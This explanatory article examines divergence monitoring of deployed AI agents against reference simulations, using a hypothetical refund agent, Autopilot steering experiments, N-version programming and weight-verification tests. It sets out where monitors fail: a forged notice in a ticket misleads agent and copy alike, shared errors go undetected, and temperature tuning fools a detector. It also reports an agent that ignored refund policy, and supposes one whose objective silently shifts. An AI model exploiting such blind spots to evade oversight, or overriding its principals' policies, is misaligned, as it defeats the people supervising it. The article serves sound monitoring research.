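# Detecting changes in deployed AI agents by comparing them with a reference simulation

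## The agent, the reference and the alarm

Divergence monitoring is a way of supervising an AI agent while it works. An agent is an AI system that completes a task by taking a sequence of actions, such as calling software or steering a car. A second system, the reference, predicts what the agent should do next. Software compares the prediction with what the agent does, and if they differ enough, a person reviews the case. The hope is that a change inside the agent, which nobody can see directly, will make its actions differ from the predictions.

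Developers also test agents before release, but those tests miss a good deal. In a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, 2026) point out that such tests mostly run in controlled settings, and that the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. Agents therefore need monitoring after release too, and in late 2025 people still did most of it. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025) surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and found that 74% of the agents depended primarily on human evaluation, and that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in. Such close supervision gets harder as agents work faster and in greater numbers, so Chan, Ezell and colleagues (*Visibility into AI Agents*, 2024) expect software to do most real-time monitoring.

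### A refund agent

Refunds make a convenient example because the agent has few choices and those choices move money. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) describes a refund agent from Amazon's cloud division that asks a caller clarifying questions, looks up the order and processes the refund, with a live representative as backup. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers further additions to the same product, from 30 November 2026. DigitalToday, relaying a CNBC story, reports that Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own.

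A hypothetical online shop has an agent that handles 1,000 refund tickets a day. Each ticket consists of one customer's request and the messages that follow. The agent can look up an order, ask the customer a question, approve the refund, refuse it, or escalate the ticket to a member of staff. All the numbers here are illustrative. At three minutes a ticket, a person would need fifty hours to read everything the agent does in a day.

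An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a = π(h, G, T), where a is the next action, h is the history of what the agent has done and observed so far, G is its objective, and T is the set of tools it can call. For the refund agent, h consists of the customer's messages, whatever the order system returned, and the agent's own earlier steps. The policy is usually probabilistic, so the same h can lead to an approval one time and a question the next. A monitor can record h and a, but nobody can read G directly from a language model.

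### From action to alarm

The reference receives the same h as the agent and, without seeing what the agent chose, gives a probability to each of the five actions. It carries none of them out. Several things can fill this role:

- a second system in shadow mode, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls passive because the system only logs what it would have done;
- a digital twin, meaning a simulation that live data keep up to date;
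- a copy of the agent;
- a trusted model, one whose behaviour people have checked enough to rely on, though it may be less capable than the agent.

The shop's reference approves 60% of tickets, or about 600 a day. The 60% is an average over very different cases. The reference nearly always approves a ticket for a kettle that arrived in pieces, and almost never approves one for a coat worn for a year.

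The reference represents the agent's ordinary behaviour, which may be bad. If the shop's agent has been too stingy since its first day, a reference built from its records will be stingy too, and comparing the two will not reveal the problem. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, argues from a similar worry against learning the reference from data at all. A second learned model would resemble the first, so Onnes proposes that people write down their expectations explicitly, for instance as norms or protocols. The objection matters less when the aim is to detect a change, which only requires checking whether the agent still behaves as it did.

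The monitor then compares the agent's action with the one the reference expected and computes the divergence, a number that is small when the two match and large when they differ. *DriftGuard* (2026) counts an action as drifted if it differs from the expected one in the choice of tool, the tool's arguments, or the order of the steps. For example, the refund agent might approve a refund that the reference would refuse, or approve $400 where the reference would approve $40. A monitor that compared only the names of the actions would miss the second difference.

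The sequence of steps also complicates the comparison, because a task can often be done sensibly in more than one way. For example, the agent can ask for a photograph before or after it looks up the order. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) handles this by comparing the agent with a set of acceptable runs. Drift begins at the first step where the agent no longer matches any run in the set. The agent may later match an acceptable run again for a while, for instance when an attacker's goal happens to need the same software call as the user's.

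Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the level of divergence at which the monitor raises an alarm. Because the agent is random and the reference is imperfect, some divergence, called the noise floor, remains even when nothing has changed. An alarm that goes off when nothing of concern has changed is a false alarm, and a threshold too close to the noise floor produces many of them. Partnership on AI warns in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures.

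The reviewer comes last, and reads the ticket and decides what to do. The agent's action may have to wait for that decision. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions among an agent's irreversible actions, so the shop holds back any payment that sets off an alarm. Chan and colleagues liken such a pause to a bank temporarily suspending an account when it suspects fraud. Organisations seem to have given less thought to what happens afterwards. Rao and colleagues record a complaint from one of their workshops that nobody was clear about the plan once a monitor detects an anomaly.

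### One ticket, twice

A customer wants a refund for a $120 coat. The agent first looks up the order, an action the reference had given a probability of 0.97. The order record shows that she bought the coat 70 days ago. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, and she mentions no fault with the coat. The table below shows the probabilities the reference then gives for the agent's next action. Divergence in the table is one minus the probability of the action the agent takes, which is the simplest score available. The shop has set its threshold at 0.95.

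| Agent's next action | Probability from the reference | Divergence | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.88 | 0.12 | No |
| Ask a question | 0.07 | 0.93 | No |
| Escalate | 0.03 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Approve | 0.02 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Look up the order again | 0.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

Suppose the agent refuses. The divergence is 0.12, the refusal goes out, and nobody at the shop ever reads the ticket.

Now suppose the agent approves. The divergence is 0.98, the payment is held, and a reviewer opens the ticket. She may find that the customer's message mentions a shop assistant who promised the customer 90 days, and that the agent weighed this correctly while the reference did not. In that case the alarm was false, and she releases the payment. If she finds no reason for the approval, she stops the payment and starts checking the agent's other approvals from that week.

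The score doesn't measure harm. An escalation would have set off the same alarm, though it takes only a few minutes of somebody's time at the shop. One surprising approval also doesn't prove much. An agent whose odds matched the reference's exactly would still approve one in fifty coats like this, so a monitor may also add up the divergence over many tickets.

### Rule checkers and judge models

Two more familiar kinds of monitor also watch what an agent does, and it is easy to mistake either for this one.

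A rule checker tests each action against fixed prohibitions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small programming language for writing these rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether Bob is a family member. If he isn't, the agent must stop and ask the user to confirm. Such rules run in milliseconds and work well against dangers that somebody has foreseen. In the paper's tests, they prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by code-running agents.

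A rule against all refunds after 30 days would have blocked the coat refund, but also every late refund that the shop would have been glad to pay. A more basic problem is that a rule has to name a forbidden action, and a healthy agent approves refunds hundreds of times a day. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that a comprehensive set of rules takes a lot of manual work and still leaves gaps.

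Their own system falls between a rule checker and a reference. Like a reference, it derives its standard of normal behaviour from past runs, but it doesn't predict the agent's next action. It extracts patterns from records of the agent's normal tool calls, turns them into constraints, and flags any run that breaks one for further investigation. On test sets from healthcare and corporate procurement, it reached F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96 (F1 falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Each set held 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones, so nearly one run in five was abnormal, a far higher share than any operator would want in practice.

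A judge model is a language model that reads what the agent has done and rates it as good or bad. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a released example called AlignmentCheck. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats the same judgement as a function that returns 1 or 0. If a user asks a cooking assistant for recipes, the function returns 1 for a search for vegetarian dinners and 0 for a query of medical records. OpenAI runs a judge over its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the judge reviews tool use and the models' internal reasoning within 30 minutes of an interaction ending, assigns a category and a severity, and sends suspicious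 cases to people.

A judge rates an action after reading it, whereas the reference's prediction is fixed beforehand. Suppose the agent adds a note to the coat ticket about a loyal customer who has had a difficult month. A judge might read the note and find the approval reasonable, but the reference's 0.02 stays the same whatever the agent writes. A judge can do better when an action is unusual but plainly fine, because it can pass the action, while a divergence score shows only that the action is unusual.

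*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) detects drift with deterministic algorithms instead of a judge, because a judge may rate the same run differently on different occasions, adding its own randomness to the agent's. The objection also partly applies to a reference built from a language model, since its forecasts can be inconsistent too.

One practical advantage of comparison is that it doesn't require knowing the right answer. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that a run whose sequence of tool calls departed from a reference sequence was nearly three times as likely to fail, and measuring the departure required no labels of correct and incorrect results. This is encouraging for detecting agents that fail at their tasks, but an agent with a new objective might not fail at them.

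### The argument in five premises

The most ambitious use of such a monitor is to detect an objective shift, which is a change in what the agent's choices aim at rather than in its skill, inputs or surroundings. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, G changes while h and T stay the same. Suppose the refund agent used to aim at correct decisions but now aims at high customer ratings, and nobody at the shop knows. The argument that the monitor would detect this shift is as follows.

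1. **The reference predicts ordinary behaviour well.** While nothing is wrong, the agent approves the kettles and refuses the coats much as the reference expects.
2. **Ordinary variation causes few enough alarms to review.** The shop's staff can read every ticket that sets off an alarm, every day, and read it with some care.
3. **The reference sees the same world as the agent.** Whatever reaches the agent through messages, photographs and order records reaches the reference as well.
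4. **A changed objective changes the actions that the monitor compares.** An agent in pursuit of ratings handles at least some tickets differently from an agent in pursuit of correct decisions, and the difference lies in something the monitor records.
5. **The divergence grows large enough before serious harm occurs.** The alarm goes off while the shop can still stop the payments or afford the ones it has made.

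Therefore, the monitor would catch an objective shift in time.

The argument assumes that the reviewer can recognise a wrong refund when she sees one. It also requires two kinds of evidence. The shop could use a month of ordinary tickets to measure how well its reference predicts the agent's actions and how many alarms its staff must read. But it could not learn how a changed objective would affect those actions from any number of ordinary tickets, because the objective is the same in all of them. The shop also has only one threshold for both limiting alarms and detecting changes. Raising it gives the staff less to read but lets the agent stray further before they are alerted.

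## Shadow systems and digital twins

An AI system runs in shadow mode when it receives live inputs and makes decisions that are recorded but not carried out, as the shop's reference does. Carmakers use shadow mode too, but in the best-documented case, Tesla's, the system being tested runs in shadow mode, rather than the reference.

Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years* quotes a letter about the year 2019 from Tesla lawyer Eric Williams to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Williams wrote that features still in development "run silently in the background without actuating any vehicle controls whatsoever" in customers' cars. Tesla does this to find out how a feature would perform on real roads before releasing it. Virtually all customers consent, Williams wrote, and the fleet numbers in the hundreds of thousands.

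A Tesla post from September 2016, reproduced in Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*, describes one way Tesla judges a silent feature. Radar can detect a road sign or a bridge ahead without showing whether the car will pass underneath it. The car's computer records when it would have braked, compares that with what the driver did, and uploads the result. Once several cars have driven safely past the sign, Tesla adds it to a list of harmless objects. The cars start to brake by themselves only when the data show that false braking would be rare, and then only mildly.

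Here the human drives while the software under test runs silently, without controlling the car. If the software would have braked where the driver continued safely, the mismatch counts against the software. In monitoring, the agent acts while the trusted system runs silently, so a mismatch counts against the agent, and it matters immediately because the agent's action takes effect. The shop could use both arrangements. Before launch, staff would handle the tickets while the agent ran silently, and the shop would count the refunds that the agent would have paid and the staff refused. After launch, the agent would handle the tickets while the reference ran silently. In both arrangements, the silent system's decisions never take effect, which limits what anyone can learn from them.

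Tesla's billions of shadow miles therefore provide evidence about how to test new software against human drivers, but little evidence about whether a silent reference can supervise a system already in control.

### Autopilot and a second network

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017), from MIT, came much closer to a monitor. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steered a car while the researchers' own neural network computed how it would have steered. When the two steering angles differed enough, a screen alerted the driver. The researchers could not see inside Autopilot, and they compared only its outputs with those of their network. The hardware and software are long out of date, but this kind of monitoring needs the same arrangement.

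The network took in the changes in a forward-facing camera's video over the past second and output a single steering angle. The training data came from 420 hours of driving by 16 Teslas with Autopilot in control. Because cars mostly go straight, a network trained on all of those hours would have learned to keep the wheel near the centre. The researchers therefore picked frames evenly across steering angles from ten degrees left to ten degrees right, which left about 100,000 frames for training.

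The second system had no access to Autopilot's design, but it learned to reproduce Autopilot's steering angles. Although Fridman and colleagues call it independently trained, it is therefore a model of Autopilot's ordinary behaviour, including its faults. If Autopilot regularly drifted too close to the kerb on left-hand bends, the second system would probably have learned to do the same.

To measure divergence, software scaled both angles so that ten degrees left became −1 and ten degrees right became 1, and set anything beyond those limits to the limit. It then took the difference at each video frame and added up the differences over one second, or 30 frames. The best threshold was 10, which corresponds to an average gap of about 3.3 degrees over that second. A single odd frame can add at most 2 to the sum, so it can't trigger an alarm alone.

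The researchers used 6,500 disengagements, moments when the driver took back control or Autopilot gave it up, as examples of Autopilot in difficulty. They marked the period from five seconds before each disengagement to one second after. They sampled one-second windows evenly from these periods and from ordinary driving, and checked whether they could tell the two apart using the divergence score. At a threshold of 10, the mean of the two error rates (missed disengagements and false alarms) was 9.6%, which gives an accuracy of 90.4%.

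This result supports the argument's first premise, that a reference can predict ordinary behaviour well. If the network had steered very differently from Autopilot on uneventful stretches of road, no threshold would have separated the windows so cleanly.

It is much weaker evidence of how many alarms on a real road would be true. Half of the test windows came from around a disengagement, but 6,500 six-second periods would fill only about eleven of the 420 hours of driving, or less than 3%. At similar error rates, most live alarms would probably be false.

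Fridman and colleagues also describe their main result, 90.4%, in two ways. In the abstract, they write that the system predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging. That would be a detection rate, and a system with a high detection rate can still raise many false alarms. In the method section, they derive the figure as an accuracy over evenly sampled windows. The method section is the better guide, because 90.4% is 100% minus the 9.6% mean error.

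A disengagement is also an imperfect sign that something was wrong. The researchers treated every disengagement as a scene that a human could handle better, but a driver may take the wheel just to leave the motorway. And the last second of each six-second period comes after the handover, when the driver may already be steering, so a window from that second may reflect only a difference between how the person and the network steer.

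The group tested the system on the road in a Tesla Model S fitted with a camera, a small computer and a 23-inch screen. A warning took less than 200 milliseconds to travel from camera to screen. In a demonstration during the evening rush hour, the system appeared to warn the driver of several difficult situations in advance. The group called this a proof of concept and did not report how many warnings were true or false.

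### Errors that both systems make

A comparison exposes an error only if the second system doesn't make the same one. Fridman and colleagues ran a simpler experiment, on photographs, whose results show how many errors go undetected because both systems make them.

One study treated the image classifier ResNet-50 as the system in charge and compared its labels with those of a second classifier, VGG-16. The two networks ranked different labels first on 11,645 images, 23.3% of the ImageNet validation set, and ResNet-50 was wrong on 62.4% of these. If a person reviewed all of them and always chose the right label, ResNet-50's error rate would fall from 25.2% to 10.7%. Reviewing the same number of randomly chosen images would lower it only to 19.3%, so disagreement is a good guide to which images to review.

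On the remaining 10.7% of images, about 5,300, both networks chose the same wrong label. Even a perfect reviewer can't correct these errors, because she never sees the images. There are also more of them than chance would produce. VGG-16 had an error rate of 29.0%, so if the networks' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 7.3% of the images (0.252 × 0.290) and would have chosen the same wrong label on only some of those.

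In the abstract of the 2017 paper, Fridman and colleagues wrote that disagreement was enough to "arbitrarily improve" accuracy, given human supervision. This is trivially true for steering angles, because the threshold can be lowered until a person checks everything. Labels have no such threshold, so the error rate can't be reduced below 10.7% this way. Fridman and colleagues dropped the word "arbitrarily" in the later workshop version.

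Software engineers had met the same problem decades earlier. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how the Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps, which are movable surfaces on the wings. Two separate programs ran on different microprocessors, and the aircraft continuously compared their outputs. If the difference exceeded a threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay, and the crew could still fly and land safely using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

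Engineers who favoured such designs assumed that separately written programs would fail separately. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and published the full results in 1986. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. It first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and checked the answers against another program that they had already tested heavily.

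Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But when they failed, they often failed together. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

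One of the shared mistakes came from checking whether three points lay on a straight line, which the program could do by computing the angle they form. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suggested, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which earlier users had already debugged.

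Some proponents of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracies in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment's main finding also holds for AI programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents from five product families, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, whereas about 115 such failures would be expected if they failed independently.

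Using a different vendor's agent did not reliably help. Ron and colleagues compared programs from different agents and found 158 pairs in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification in effect asked for the smallest circle containing three points, but these programs computed the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger.

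Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. The worst case improved more, from 10,469 failures for a single program to 419 for a trio. Voting removed the failures unique to one program but not those that several programs shared.

The shop should expect something similar if its agent and its reference are both language models trained on much the same text. For example, a customer might send a forged receipt that would mislead both models. If the agent approves the refund and the reference had given approval a probability of 0.95, no alarm goes off. Low divergence is therefore weak evidence that a refund was right.

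An objective shift differs because it would change the agent but not the reference. Neither experiment with the missile program provides evidence on whether a comparison would reveal such a shift. They do give reason to doubt that two systems are independent just because different people or companies built them.

### Digital twins and residuals

The second network in the Autopilot experiment did the same job as the system it was checking. A digital twin instead simulates one particular object, such as a factory pump, using live data from that object.

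Engineers distinguish a twin from two simpler things by the direction in which data flow automatically. A static model, or digital model, has no automatic link to the pump at all. If the pump wears, the model stays as it was until someone types in new figures. A digital shadow receives the pump's sensor readings automatically, but a person has to make any change to the pump. In a digital twin in the strict sense, data flow automatically both ways, so the simulation might slow the pump down when it predicts overheating. In practice people often say "digital twin" for both of the linked kinds, and most of the research on twins in manufacturing stops at the one-way link. (A digital shadow is also not the same thing as shadow mode. One term describes which way data flow, the other whether anyone carries out a system's decisions.)

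For the refund agent, a static model might be a table of last year's approval rates by product type. A digital shadow would take in today's orders, stock levels and return policy, and simulate how the agent should handle incoming tickets. If the simulation could also lower the agent's refund limit automatically, it would be a digital twin in the strict sense. A monitor that only alerts a person needs just the shadow's one-way link.

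The standard way to detect a fault using such a simulation is to look at the residual, the difference between the measured value and the predicted one.

1. The simulation predicts that, at the current motor speed, the pump should deliver 40 litres of water a minute.
2. A flow meter measures 38.3 litres.
3. Software subtracts the prediction from the measurement, which leaves a residual of −1.7 litres.
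4. Software compares the residual with the expected noise. During a month when the pump was known to be healthy, the residuals scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 litres. The new residual is 3.4 standard deviations from zero, and with the threshold at three, the alarm goes off.

Three standard deviations is a common threshold because healthy readings seldom stray that far. If the noise is normally distributed, about one reading in 370 does. Even so, a meter that reports every minute would set off about four false alarms a day. A delay like the one on the A310 removes many of them, since a chance deviation rarely lasts.

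The flow residual alone shows the engineer that something has changed, but a second sensor can help show whether to replace the pump or the flow meter. Suppose the simulation also predicts how much current the motor draws, and the second sensor measures it. Wear inside the pump would disturb the residuals for both flow and current, whereas a broken flow meter would disturb only the one for flow.

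The pump simulation needs the current motor speed and water temperature to make useful predictions. But if it also keeps updating its estimate of a healthy pump's output, its predictions will come to include gradual wear, and the residual will stay near zero while the pump fails. Similarly, the shop's reference needs today's tickets as input, but if it is also retrained every night on the agent's latest approvals, its predictions will slowly drift along with the agent's behavior.

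Residuals are easier to use with AI agents whose outputs are numbers. In the Autopilot experiment, the divergence was a sum of residuals, because one steering angle can be subtracted from another. "Refuse" can't be subtracted from "approve", so the shop's monitor has to use the probability of the action instead. Agents can also vary more than pumps. Physics determines how much water a pump delivers at a given speed, so its noise floor comes mainly from the meter and the imperfections of the simulation. An agent adds variation of its own when it has more than one reasonable action, such as asking for a photograph or looking up the order. Success with pumps is therefore only a loose guide to how well a monitor will work with agents.

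### The Information Digital Twin

*The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) applied the idea directly to AI agents. Its monitor, the Information Digital Twin, tracked 21 agents that had learned to make a simulated robot run. The robot, HalfCheetah, has one front leg and one back leg, and the agents controlled it by applying torque to its joints.

Despite the name, the monitor contains no simulated robot and doesn't predict the agent's next action. It receives copies of three things at every step: what the agent observed (S), what it did (A), and what it observed next (S′). From these it calculates how closely the three hang together, a quantity that Hafez and colleagues call bipredictability:

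P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a quantity is. MI is mutual information, which here measures how much knowing the previous observation and the action together reduces uncertainty about the next observation. P is zero if the next observation is independent of that pair, and it cannot exceed 0.5. Across the 21 agents, P averaged 0.33 in normal operation.

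The monitor tracks three more channels alongside P: the uncertainty about the next observation given the previous observation and action, the uncertainty about the previous observation and action given the next observation, and the difference between the two. An outside disturbance should mainly raise the first uncertainty, while a problem in the agent should mainly raise the second, so in principle the pattern can help locate a fault. The researchers have not yet automated that step.

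The rest of the method is ordinary residual-based detection, with the agent's own past as the prediction. The monitor calculated each channel over 300-step windows that started every 50 steps, and learned each channel's mean and standard deviation from 14 undisturbed episodes. The researchers then disturbed the robot for the rest of the trial, and the monitor registered a detection as soon as any channel was more than three standard deviations from its mean.

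The 168 trials exposed each of 21 agents to eight disturbances. Three added different amounts of noise to the motors, two added noise to the observations, two pushed on the torso, and one made gravity 10% stronger. The monitor detected the disturbance in 89.3% of trials, with a median delay of 42 windows. Applying the same three-standard-deviation rule to the agent's reward, the score it had learned to maximise, detected 44.0%, with a median delay of 184 windows.

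Part of this advantage comes from having four channels, any of which could set off the alarm, against one for reward. Comparing single channels is fairer, and each of the four alone detected between 69% and 73% of the disturbances, still well ahead of reward. An agent can partly compensate for a noisy sensor and keep earning a good score, so a measure of the interaction itself would plausibly detect such trouble sooner.

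The results lack a false-alarm rate. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did no dedicated analysis of false positives on held-out, undisturbed data, and the only false-alarm figure they quote, zero, comes from a separate study of image-recognition networks. A rough calculation shows why this matters. If each channel follows a normal distribution, and the four channels are independent of one another and from one window to the next, then 42 windows give 42 × 4 = 168 chances of a false alarm (the match with the number of trials is a coincidence). Each has a probability of 0.27%, so the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9973^168, or about 37%.

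The real probability of a false alarm is probably lower, because the windows and channels are far from independent. Neighbouring windows share five-sixths of their steps, and one channel is just the difference between two others. The reward results also suggest a lower probability. Roughly 700 windows followed the start of each disturbance. If those windows were independent, a single channel would cross its threshold by chance in about 85% of trials, but the reward channel did so in only 44%, even with the robot under disturbance. This shows only that the simple calculation is too pessimistic. Without undisturbed trials of the same length, nobody can tell how many of the monitor's detections would have happened anyway.

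Hafez and colleagues also designed a return path through which the monitor would filter the agent's observations or damp its actions when something went wrong, but they haven't tested it. The system they tested had a one-way link, so it was closer to a digital shadow than to a digital twin in the strict sense.

The more important limit for detecting objective shifts is that the researchers froze every agent's policy before the trials began, so that any change in the measurements would come from the disturbance and not from further learning. The disturbances altered what the agent sensed, how the motors carried out its commands, or the forces on the robot's body. The agent's objective, the G in π(h, G, T), stayed the same throughout. In a related study of language-model dialogue that the researchers cite, the monitor detected every contradiction, change of topic and non sequitur injected into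 the conversation, but that study did not vary the model's objective either.

The fourth premise, that a changed objective changes what the monitor compares, is therefore untested here, and P may be poorly suited to detecting such a change. P measures how predictably observations, actions and outcomes are related, whatever the agent's objective. If an agent switched from running forwards to running backwards and did it equally well, the relationship might be as predictable as before, and P could stay near 0.33.

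## Using a copy of the agent as the reference

A copy of the agent is an obvious reference because it should predict the agent's actions better than a pump-style simulation or a weaker model. On launch day, the shop could save the agent's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds to its input, and then run the saved model on every ticket. The copy would have any faults the agent had at launch, and the two would sometimes act differently on the same ticket because an agent's response can vary even when its input doesn't. Any further difference would have to come from something that had changed for the agent but not for the copy.

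Several things can change. They include the weights, the instructions and tools, the memory, the text the agent reads while it works, the mix of tickets, and the world that the tickets describe. The shop could use three kinds of copy to look for them:

- **A frozen copy with the same context** has the launch-day weights and receives everything that today's agent receives. (The context is all the text a model has in front of it when it acts.)
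- **A copy with a cleaned context** has today's weights, but software removes or masks part of the text.
- **An earlier version** has the launch-day weights, instructions, tools and memory, and receives only the new ticket.

The table shows which changes would make the agent's actions differ from those of each copy.

| What changes | Example at the shop | Frozen copy, same context | Copy with cleaned context | Earlier version |
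|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider retrains the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instructions or tools | A manager tells the agent to keep customers happy | No | Only if the cleaning removes the new line | Yes |
| Memory | A false note about the returns policy gets into memory | No | Yes, if the cleaning removes the note | Yes |
| Text in a ticket | A message contains a disguised order to approve | No | Yes, if the cleaning removes the order | No |
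| Incoming tasks | Far more people return gifts after Christmas | No | No | No |
| The world | A courier starts breaking kettles | No | No | No |

The last two rows are mostly good news. If more kettles arrive broken, the agent should approve more refunds, and its copies will too. A monitor that compared this month's approval rate with last month's would raise a false alarm.

The row about text in a ticket is the worrying one. Suppose the customer with the 70-day-old coat adds a fake notice from head office to her message, saying that all coat refunds must be approved. The agent obeys it. The frozen copy reads the same notice, so its probability of approval rises from 0.02 to, say, 0.97. The divergence therefore falls from 0.98 to 0.03, and the refund is paid without anyone reading the ticket.

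A copy can reveal a change in the agent only if the copy does not change in the same way. The third premise of the five-premise argument requires the reference to receive everything that reaches the agent, so the forged notice will mislead the copy too. Withholding the customer's message from the copy would prevent this, but the copy would then also miss an honest explanation, such as a shop assistant's promise of 90 days.

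### Changed weights

Like most businesses, the shop probably rents its model from a provider and can't inspect the weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way for customers to check the weights without seeing them. The customer sends each prompt several times to both the rented model and a copy of the published weights, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

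The test needs a measure of how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word) or the same character. If k is that count, p and p′ are answers from the published weights, and q and q′ are answers from the rented model, the distance between the two models is

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where E means the average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the models are identical, answers resemble each other as much between the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance alone would produce, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate it many times.

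In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. The alterations included storing the weights at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers send prompts to a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and eleven of the endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the published weights.

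Another of their experiments is more relevant to objective shifts. They trained a Llama model briefly on computer code and then tested it on continuations of Wikipedia passages. The test detected the training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. Retraining can therefore alter a model's output even on unrelated text. This gives the fourth premise some support for shifts caused by a change of weights. But the test also detects harmless retraining, and it compares whole passages, which carry far more information than a choice among five actions.

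Many commercial models have no published weights. A customer's statistical test of such a model can only compare the endpoint with its own past answers, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of rented models. The shop could save a few hundred answers on launch day, but it would have to keep repeating the test. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 45.83% of 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers failed a test of the model's identity. They warn that an endpoint that passes one day may not be consistent later.

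Agents make this harder, because a provider can legitimately change how a model runs without changing its weights. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited honest services that ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine permitted configurations. Model Equality Testing rejected every service that had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. *CertClaim* also measured how far a coding agent's behaviour moved from the default. On a standardised scale, the median distances were 4.6 to 13.5 for three permitted configurations, but only 1.7 to 3.1 for three versions with altered weights, including one modified to remove its ability to refuse requests. No single threshold around the default can therefore accept the honest services and catch the altered models.

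Their solution is to collect reference runs under every permitted configuration and to reject a service only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. This worked well, with an average AUC of 0.992. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) But the method also used special test questions outside the agent's normal work. The agent's behaviour on its coding tasks barely distinguished the three altered models from the original. Coding tasks presumably give a model little reason to refuse, so removing its refusals changes little there. A refund agent's weights could likewise change in ways that ordinary tickets seldom reveal.

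### Re-running the agent's answers

A more precise check is to take an answer the agent has already given and re-run it on a trusted copy. The difficulty is randomness. A language model scores every possible next token, and in the most common method the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this difficulty by giving both models the same seed, a number that determines the random noise.

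1. The provider's model writes an answer using an agreed seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the trusted copy, which yields the copy's scores for every position in one pass.
3. Software adds the same noise to those scores and finds the token that the copy would have picked at each position.
4. Where the tokens match, the divergence is zero. Where they differ, it is the gap between the two tokens' totals on the copy, up to a cap.
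5. Software averages the divergence over many tokens and compares it with the average from runs known to be honest.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The rest differed because computers round numbers after each addition, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different result. The order depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with random choice switched off, produced 80 different outputs. Even so, 300 tokens were enough for almost perfect detection (AUC above 0.999) of a model stored at 4-bit precision. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and the subtlest were sometimes hard to separate from differences caused only by the type of hardware.

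If the agent and its copy shared a random seed, the shop would see far fewer chance differences between them. When a healthy agent happened to approve a late coat, the copy would nearly always approve it too, so an approval that the copy didn't reproduce would be much stronger evidence that the agent had changed.

When the two sides can't share a seed, Karvonen and colleagues suggest scoring each token by how low a probability the copy assigns it, much as the shop's simple score does for actions. Detecting some changes, including lower precision, then takes roughly five to ten times as many samples as with the shared-seed method. A provider with a degraded model can also easily fool this score by adjusting the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, until the average looks right.

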